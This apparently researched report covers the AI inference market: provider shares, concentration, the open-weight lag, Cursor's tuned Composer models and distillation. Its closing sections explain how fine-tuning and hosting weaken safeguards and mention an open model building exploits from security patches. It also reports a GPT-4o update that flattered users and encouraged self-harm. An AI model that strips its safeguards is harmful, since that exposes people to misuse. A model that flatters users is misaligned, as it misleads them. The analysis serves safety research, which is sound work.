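Much of the new traffic went to model developers rather than independent inference firms. On 27 November, DeepSeek's own service handled 16.7% of OpenRouter's tokens and Tencent's 12.5%, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), an outside tracker. DeepInfra had the largest share of any independent provider, at 7.8%. Publishing weights lets other firms serve a model, but the developer can still charge less than they do or attract customers who prefer to buy directly from it.

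### Why tokens and revenue diverge

Tokens are the better measure of who uses the models, while revenue shows who can afford to train the next ones. If open models have a share *s* of the tokens and closed models cost *k* times as much per token, then

open share of revenue = *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

In Nagle and Yue's figures, open models' share of tokens (*s*) is 0.207 and the ratio of closed to open prices (*k*) is 6.4. These values imply that open models earn 3.9% of revenue, close to the 4.2% Nagle and Yue observed. Open models can process most of the tokens and still earn much less than half the revenue. With 69% of tokens and a sixfold price gap, they would earn 27%.

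Vercel's figures imply that closed models cost at least ten times as much per token as open models in June, but only about six times as much in July. Its customers may have started using more expensive open models or cheaper closed ones.

Vantage estimates what each provider on OpenRouter earns by combining its token count with posted prices. The table gives Vantage's figures for some providers on 26 August 2026. The last column is billings divided by tokens.

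| Provider | Tokens (billions) | Estimated billings | Billings per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,280 | $3,260,000 | $2.55 |
| Anthropic's own service | 176 | $1,350,000 | $7.69 |
| DeepSeek | 876 | $598,000 | $0.68 |
| Together | 164 | $378,000 | $2.31 |
| Xiaomi | 1,610 | $290,000 | $0.18 |
| Modal | 56 | $281,000 | $5.06 |
| Fireworks | 50 | $212,000 | $4.22 |
| DeepInfra | 528 | $84,000 | $0.16 |
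| Baseten | 12 | $22,000 | $1.85 |

Xiaomi handled nine times as many tokens as Anthropic's own service and earned about a fifth as much. Modal and Fireworks earned more per token than OpenAI, probably because they sold mostly large open models. Moonshot averaged $4.85 on its own service.

The dollar amounts are probably too high, so they are less reliable than the ranking of providers. Vantage's estimates for all providers add up to about $17 million that day, or $6.2 billion a year. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $140 million in July. With a fee of about 5%, that implies customer spending of $2.8 billion a year. Growth between July and late August explains part of the difference. Discounts for cached input may explain more, because Vantage bases its estimates on list prices without those discounts.

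Free use widens the gap between tokens and revenue. About 28% of the tokens that day brought in no revenue. Most of these went to unreleased models that developers were testing under false names, and Nvidia gave away another 978 billion. A developer that offers a model free can rise quickly in a ranking by tokens without earning anything.

Usage and revenue also diverge within a single closed developer. On 27 November GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, handled 49% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter but earned 1.9% of OpenAI's revenue there, according to Vantage. Luna's list price was $0.20 per million input tokens, but customers paid about $0.07 on average because 78% of the input came from the cache at a discount. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had list prices 30 times Luna's. Some of what looks like competition between open and closed models is therefore a division between simple, high-volume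 work and harder work that customers will pay more for. Sacra reports that developers increasingly send easier tasks to cheap open models.

Token counts can also mislead about how much work a model does. If one model fixes a bug with 20,000 tokens and another fixes it with 5,000, the first is counted as having four times the usage. OpenRouter warns that a higher token total does not by itself mean that customers prefer a model.

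### Concentration at each layer

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so an inference market split equally among ten providers has an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If all ten rent chips and one company makes 90% of those chips, that company alone adds 90² = 8,100 to the HHI of the chip market. If ten more providers of the same size enter, the inference HHI falls to 500, but the chip HHI stays above 8,100.

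Real figures differ in the same way between inference providers and model developers. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that HHI, which makes the figures easier to compare. All the HHIs in this table except Du's are calculated from the published shares or amounts.

| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Providers on OpenRouter by tokens, August 2026 (Vantage) | about 820 | 12 |
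| The same providers by estimated billings | about 890 | 11 |
| The same billings, with closed developers and their main clouds combined | about 1,500 | 6 or 7 |
| Model developers, early 2026 (Du) | 2,086 | 5 |
| Model developers by OpenRouter revenue, one week in September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | about 4,400 | 2 |
| Chips, if one maker has 90% | at least 8,100 | 1 |

The third row counts Anthropic and Amazon's two Claude services as one seller, OpenAI and Microsoft as another, and Google's services as a third. This grouping is approximate because Amazon and Microsoft also sell other developers' models, and one large entry in Vantage's table has no name but probably belongs to Google. The three sellers took about 65% of the billings, while Modal, Fireworks and Baseten together took about 5%.

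Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that the HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 among model developers between early 2023 and early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months. This counts against the prediction that one developer would come to dominate the market. But the datasets Du describes cover prices, training costs and model features, so it is unclear whether the market shares refer to tokens, revenue or something else. The figures also don't measure competition among the firms that host open models.

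Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" because its HHI of 2,086 is below 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 US merger guidelines. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission lowered that threshold to 1,800 in their 2023 guidelines, which would class the market as highly concentrated. The agencies use the threshold to decide which mergers deserve suspicion, so a high HHI doesn't prove that customers are paying too much.

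The market can be more concentrated for particular kinds of work than it is overall. Demirer and colleagues found that the HHI among developers in 2025 was close to 8,000 for translation, and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. A company that needs a translation model may have fewer real alternatives than you would expect from the overall figure.

Leading developers did not keep their positions for long, though. Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google led in the middle of the year, and xAI overtook both for a time after August. The ten most used models in December had about 60% of the tokens, and none of them existed in February. Even so, high revenue gives closed developers an advantage that monthly rankings do not show.

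### Sales that the data leave out

OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market in 2025, according to Nagle and Yue's three estimates. Microsoft's AI Foundry processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of that year, roughly as many as OpenRouter did in the whole year. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter had grown to about 250 trillion tokens a month by mid-2026, but the rest of the market has grown too.

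The aggregator's customers are also unusual. Many are young software companies, and programming made up nearly half of their recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data. Lisk (2026) points out that these customers can compare prices and change models with little technical effort. A company that buys directly from one developer would find it harder to switch. Aggregator data therefore probably overstate how readily the average customer would move to an open model.

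Direct sales are the largest omission from OpenRouter's figures for closed models. Most large companies that buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or the big clouds don't need an aggregator, so their contracts don't appear there. Nagle and Yue think this makes open models look more popular on OpenRouter than they are in the whole market. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions, which earn closed developers money without per-token sales.

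OpenRouter's data leave out most of what independent inference firms do. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over twice as many as all of OpenRouter's providers handled on 26 August. Only about 0.1% of Fireworks' tokens went through OpenRouter. Vantage estimates that Baseten earned the equivalent of $8 million a year through OpenRouter, compared with a reported run rate of $600 million in May. Much of Baseten's business comes from dedicated deployments, which don't go through any public marketplace.

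Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models from their study because each is made for one customer and has no standard price. But those models are central to the claim that inference firms spread capability. If Fireworks' 95% figure is right, the studies of OpenRouter leave out nearly all the tokens Fireworks serves.

Self-hosting is even harder to measure. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own chips may leave no trace except the download, which does not show whether anyone used the model. A bank could process billions of tokens a day without appearing in any of these market shares. It would also pay nothing to the model's developer or to an inference provider, so its usage would not show up in even complete revenue figures.

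## Whether cheap serving and fine-tuning let followers catch up

Whether followers are catching up depends on what their models can do and how long after the leaders' models they can do it. Market share is not a reliable measure of this, because a model can win customers on price while being much weaker than the best closed models. Inference and fine-tuning firms may help followers by making models cheaper to run and modify, but the leaders can use many of the same improvements.

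### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper. A developer that spends *i* dollars on computing gets a number of operations, f_h(*i*), that depends on the price of hardware. Its algorithms, f_a, then determine how well the resulting model performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(*i*))

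Better chips or algorithms raise the performance that the same money buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets better performance from the same budget. Suppose a follower can afford C units of computing, a leader can afford 10C, and efficiency then triples. The follower can now train a model that used to take 3C, and the leader one that used to take 30C. The leader still has ten times as much effective computing, but the follower can train a model it couldn't before.

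Both effects show up in data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, V3.2 scores 146 and the original GPT-4 126. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month as V3.2, scores 154.

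If both budgets stay constant, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's old level is simple to calculate. Let the leader have R times as much computing, and let efficiency multiply by *g* each year. Then

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln *g*

With a tenfold difference in computing and a threefold yearly gain, the lag is 2.1 years, and it stays constant as long as progress continues at that rate. Faster progress would shorten the lag but would not narrow the gap between the two computing budgets.

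A free serving engine helps leaders as well as followers. If it triples a chip's output, a small company and OpenAI can both let their coding agents try three solutions for the price of one. Inference firms help followers more when a technique only works at large scale, such as spreading a model's expert blocks over dozens of chips, because they can pool the traffic of many small customers.

### When the gap changes

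The ratio between leader and follower stays constant only if both get the same gains and neither changes its budget. Pilz and colleagues expect neither condition to hold in practice. They found that large investors had been doubling their training spending every two years. If the follower's spending stays flat, a tenfold gap becomes twentyfold after two years, and in the example the follower's lag grows by nearly four months every year.

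Secrecy also favours the leaders. OpenAI's engineers can read vLLM's code without publishing their own. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. If a leader has a private method that doubles its efficiency, a tenfold gap again becomes twentyfold. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their own teams less than they cost outside customers.

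Diminishing returns help followers catch up. Suppose a model's error rate halves with every tenfold increase in effective computing. If a follower makes errors on 8% of tasks and the leader on 4%, a hundredfold gain in efficiency for both brings them to 2% and 1%. The leader still has ten times as much effective computing, but many customers would no longer pay much for the difference. Followers can catch up completely on some tasks, such as recognising a fixed list of voice commands, because improvement beyond a certain level is worthless.

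A small advantage can still be worth a lot when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. Leaders may also have used their early start to tie customers to their other products.

The model assumes that people have only the capabilities they can train themselves, which is no longer true once a developer publishes its weights. A company that downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the result of all the computing Moonshot used to make it. Access to published weights matters most for inference and fine-tuning firms, whose customers start from a model someone else has trained.

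### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can be compared with extra training by asking how much more computing a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. If an ordinary model trained with computing *b* scores f(*b*), and a tuned version scores *s*, then

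compute-equivalent gain = *b*\* ÷ *b*, where f(*b*\*) = *s*

Suppose a model's score on a legal test rises by 6 points each time its developer doubles the training compute. If fine-tuning adds 15 points, it improves the score as much as two and a half doublings would, or about 5.7 times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published methods for improving a model after its initial training, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and ways of choosing among several answers. Most of these methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. These figures are estimates based on existing results, and they describe the models of 2023.

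On the legal test, a 5.7-fold gain would cut a tenfold disadvantage to less than twofold. But if the leader tunes its own model equally well, the gap returns to tenfold. A follower therefore needs something the leader lacks or will not pursue, such as private records of good work or a task too small to interest a large laboratory. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect smaller companies to specialise, and in 2023 they pointed to finance and role-playing models that beat GPT-4 in their niches.

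Fine-tuning can also improve a model at one task without improving it at others. A model that has learned to review leases may be no better at chemistry, or may be worse at it than before.

### Cursor's coding models

The code editor Cursor has published an unusually detailed comparison between a tuned open-weight model and frontier models. It had a strong reason to tune its own model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor depended on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while competing with both companies, and the two companies' cheap flat-rate plans left it little freedom to set its own prices.

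Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, and Cursor confirmed the origin. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, also confirmed it. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot said Cursor used the model through Fireworks' platform for reinforcement learning and inference, under an authorised commercial partnership.

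Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued the model's original kind of training on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, giving Composer 2 coding tasks in simulated sessions of Cursor's own editor and rewarding good solutions. In a side experiment with a smaller Qwen model, versions that predicted code better after the first stage gained more from reinforcement learning.

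Fireworks ran the model while it attempted those tasks, and Cursor did the training. After every training step, Cursor compressed the changes in the weights and uploaded them to shared storage. The compressed changes came to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model, so Fireworks could update its copies in the United States and Europe without a direct link to the training cluster. Cursor also wrote its own low-level code for the training chips and ran hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments, which few of Fireworks' customers could do.

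The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The main figures come from Cursor's report, and those in brackets come from each model's own developer.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
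| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 improved most over its base model, Kimi K2.5, on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench. The tasks come from Cursor engineers' real work, with short, vague instructions and a median of 181 changed lines of code. They are closer to what Cursor's customers do than a public test whose typical solution changes seven to ten lines. But Cursor ran the benchmark inside the editor in which it had trained Composer 2, and Kimi K2.5 had not been trained in that editor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing, the gain was 8.6 points by Cursor's measurements but only 0.7 using Moonshot's score for Kimi K2.5.

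Reinforcement learning seems to have taught Composer 2 to solve new problems, rather than only making it more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. Cursor gave the model several attempts at each problem and found that the share it solved at least once rose along with its average score.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, using the same base model. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench, about level with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. By Cursor's figures, a task cost less than a dollar, compared with up to $11 for its rivals. These scores are again Cursor's own, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents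 and second on cost per task.

That is good evidence that a follower can reach the frontier in one valuable kind of work, but much weaker evidence that ordinary customers can, because Cursor's tuning was far more expensive than the kind Davidson and colleagues described. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so Cursor would have added about 1.7 × 10²⁵, nearly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Cursor's share of the computing rose to 85% for Composer 2.5.

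Cursor has not published the cost of the extra training for Composer 2. If it had rented H100s at $3.26 an hour and run them at a sixth of their peak eight-bit speed, the training would have cost about $47 million. Cursor used newer chips, and the estimate leaves out staff and failed experiments, so it shows only the order of magnitude. The small adapter in an earlier example cost about $5 to train. Cursor could afford the difference because its annualised revenue was reportedly above $2 billion (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026).

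### How far open-weight models lag

Most companies do not tune a model on Cursor's scale, so what they can do depends heavily on the open-weight models they start from. Several groups have measured how long these models take to match a score that closed models have already reached.

Epoch compares the best open and closed models on the ECI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on skills useful for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports results on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each. Models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the network attack,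 it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

Newer figures cover a wider range of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives separate lags for cyber benchmarks and for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data from METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete in half of its attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. The most recent figure comes from Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who scores all models on one fixed index, as described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

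| What is compared | Evaluator | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Separate cyber tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated network | AISI | July 2026 | almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
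| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | December 2026 | 64 days at release |

Raschka's figure looks far better for open models, partly because he measures the lag on the day a model comes out. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had also raised the frontier from 337 to 368 points by then. An average over several months includes the time between open releases, when the lag grows.

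A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its own result does not predict when open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

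Broad measures show no steady decline in the gap between followers and leading models. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. Mozilla found that the average gap on leading benchmarks grew from close to zero in February 2025 to 3.3 percentage points in mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. It found open models near parity in coding and general knowledge, but behind in reasoning and complex agentic work. In cyber, however, AISI found a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025, and some observers think the overall gap will soon vanish. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured said in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that "what took 10 months now takes four".

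Pilz and colleagues' model predicts a steady lag while followers and leaders both improve. Dangerous and useful abilities can still spread despite that lag. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. The research firm RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough for everyday business use. It uses the leading closed models of November 2025 as its standard and thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

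### Learning from the leaders' outputs

Followers may keep up only through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of the leaders' models. A developer with the weights of both models can train its own to match the other's probability for every possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, but can still fine-tune a model on the good answers.

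Collecting a model's outputs is cheap compared with training. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million output tokens. At that price, a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost a developer $300,000.

@IT reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and hinted at bans and sanctions. Closed developers complain about violations of their terms of service rather than copyright infringement, because the law on copyright in model weights is unsettled.

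Epoch's estimates of training compute are consistent with the suspicion that distillation helps followers catch up, but do not prove it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the compute. If efficiency triples each year, efficiency gains alone would take 2.2 years to close an elevenfold gap, so something else must have helped. That may have been distillation, but Moonshot may also have had better data, learned from published research, or trained for the kinds of problems found in benchmarks. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the compute gap may be smaller than estimated.

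If followers depend on distillation, the leaders could slow them by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, or by releasing their best models later and to fewer people. The open models that inference firms serve would then improve more slowly. But a leader can't hide its answers from people who pay for them, and each further restriction drives away some honest customers.

There is also evidence that followers can do more than copy. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV, and a model that only imitated others would be unlikely to overtake them all. Reinforcement learning that uses software tests to grade a model's code doesn't need another model's answers. The gains in Cursor's Composer 2 probably came partly from this kind of training, but they aren't conclusive evidence because Cursor has not disclosed all its training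 data.

### From adapting to building

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up has at least 64 accelerators. Renting 64 B300s at the median reserved price would cost about $235,000 a month. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below. Companies that want a model only four months behind the frontier mostly have to buy access from a firm that runs the large models for them, so inference firms clearly spread the use of strong models in this case.

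Inference and fine-tuning firms also spread the ability to adapt AI models, though very unevenly. Many companies can afford an adapter, but Cursor needed its own research team and tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to match frontier models in coding. Fireworks supplied only one part of Cursor's system.

The ability to build a strong general model has spread much less. Renting chips for a single training run is no longer the main obstacle. Under the assumptions used for Composer 2, the computing for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would cost about $16 million, which Cursor could easily afford. Yet Cursor chose to start from Kimi K2.5, which also took years of research, data collection and failed experiments to build.

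When Cursor set out to train a model from scratch, it turned to SpaceX. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, the new model would use ten to twenty times as much computing as Cursor's earlier ones and would be trained on a supercomputer equivalent to a million H100s. In July SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, trained with Cursor on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cursor called it "our most powerful model yet". SpaceX bought Cursor the following month, so Cursor gained the means to build frontier models by becoming part of one of the leaders.

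## What happens to safeguards when another firm tunes or hosts the model

A model developer can limit harmful use by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering the input and output, searching its logs for misuse, and closing the accounts of customers who break its rules. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so another firm that runs the model gets the refusals but has to supply the other safeguards itself. If that firm tunes the model, the refusals may change.

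One view is that every extra host or tuner is another place where safeguards can lapse, and someone planning harm needs only one such lapse. If each of the eighteen sellers of DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter had a 95% chance of keeping adequate safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all of them did would be about 40%.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer also cannot look for patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act to a customer, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. The developer cannot recall the model either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o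 flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model, released the same year, is open-weight. People download it more than 3 million times a month.

The opposite view is that open models make defence easier. Security teams can run them on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Outside researchers can examine the weights for faults that the developer missed or did not report. When people use an open model through a commercial provider, the provider can watch for misuse that would go unseen if they ran the model themselves.

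How much that last point matters depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models are expensive to run. An inference provider removes that barrier by selling access for a few dollars per million tokens, but it can also see what customers do with the model. Whether the provider makes the model safer or more dangerous depends largely on whether it monitors that use. If a model fits on one GPU, a person planning harm can easily avoid the provider.

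### Who controls each safeguard

The table shows who can normally change or use each safeguard. Contracts may divide the work differently, especially when a cloud provider sells a closed model.

| Arrangement | Trained refusals | Filters | Logs | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served by its developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Closed model served or tuned through a cloud | Developer; a customer's tuning may change them | Cloud, developer or both | Mainly the cloud | Cloud; the developer may also withdraw the model |
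| Open-weight model on a commercial provider | Developer at first; then whoever tunes the model | Provider; the customer may add its own | Provider, if it keeps any | Provider, but the customer may leave with the weights |
| Open-weight model run privately | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Nobody outside |

A developer that serves its own closed model controls every safeguard, but some prompts can still get past the refusals of even heavily protected closed models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The developer's advantage is that it can notice such a prompt, change its filters the same day and close the user's account.

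When a cloud provider sells access to a model, an investigation may need information from both the provider, which usually knows who the customer is, and the developer, which understands the model. Customers who tune a model through a cloud or the developer's own service don't receive the weights, so the service's operator can inspect the training examples, test the tuned model and decline to serve it.

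A commercial provider of open models could do all this too. But if it only rents out the chips, the customer installs its own serving software, and the provider may never handle a prompt. Most of Together's revenue comes from such rentals.

A developer can publish a filter with its weights, and honest customers may find it useful, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the model can switch the filter off. When the model is used privately, only safeguards in the weights can last.

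### What tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that a developer trained into a model, sometimes without the customer intending it. The size of the effect varies greatly, even between models tuned for the same profession.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with versions tuned for medicine, using high-risk medical questions in ten categories. On its main measure of unsafe answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.6, while one medical version, UltraMedical, scored 61.2 and another scored 4.8. Tuning a Qwen model raised its score from 20.7 to 26.9. The training method and examples evidently affect safety more than the subject does.

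Another study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), tested models that direct care robots and found that UltraMedical's tuning consistently improved safety. Tuning reduced safety in three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. A hospital that had read only one of the two studies could misjudge how safe UltraMedical is for its own purpose.

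*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that conclusions about tuning can change with the safety benchmark and with the evaluator that scores the answers. Some tuned models answered safety questions incoherently, and automated evaluators judged those answers unreliably. The paper recommends first choosing a specific capability that the tuning should achieve. Otherwise, one method may look safer than another only because it changed the model less.

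A customer is unlikely to notice damage to the safeguards in ordinary use. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless tuning often maintained or improved output quality while harmful behaviour returned. A company that tests only how well its model does the job would approve the new version.

Running a safety test after each round of tuning need not cost much. A thousand test prompts with 500-token answers produce half a million tokens, which cost 50 cents at $1 per million. A customer that retunes every six hours would spend $2 a day on the answers, plus the cost of scoring them. The test does need enough prompts to distinguish a real change from chance. With a thousand prompts, a rise in unsafe answers from 1.6% to 4.8% is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With a hundred prompts, the same rise is only 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be chance.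 Scoring is the harder problem, because adding prompts does not correct an unreliable evaluator's mistakes.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned dangerous information has less to reveal if its refusals fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without texts on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

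The filter has two stages. The first passes any document that contains fewer than two words from a list, which is about 92% of the documents. The second uses a small language model to judge the rest, so that an ordinary biology text is not removed because of a few suspicious words. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, 8.4% of the main training set. The milder filter used both stages in the last part of training. They tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the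 choices alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they showed no loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing material back, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

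For inference and fine-tuning firms, the result on harmless tuning may matter more. When O'Brien and colleagues tuned the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics did not rise. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of certain subjects, quickly stopped working under the same tuning. Most customers tune models for harmless reasons, so a safeguard that survives harmless tuning would prevent many accidents even if a determined attacker could defeat it.

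The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about $9,400 at $3.26 an hour per GPU. If the cost grows in proportion to the data, filtering a training set thirty times as large would cost about $280,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the filter has to run before training, so only the developer can use it, not a provider that later hosts the finished model.

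Another limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt or a search tool finds. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false information about the dangerous topics, but this gave no convincing improvement and often increased the model's score on the tests.

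Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of the same size. Multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model could help someone carry out a real attack. Filtering seems to work better for specialised facts than for general tendencies such as writing abusive messages, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much a developer could remove without harming legitimate work.

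### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if an attacker fine-tuned it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its researchers made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests, and tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the weights of these versions.

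The researchers compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

In biology, the tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Tuning helped little in cybersecurity, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

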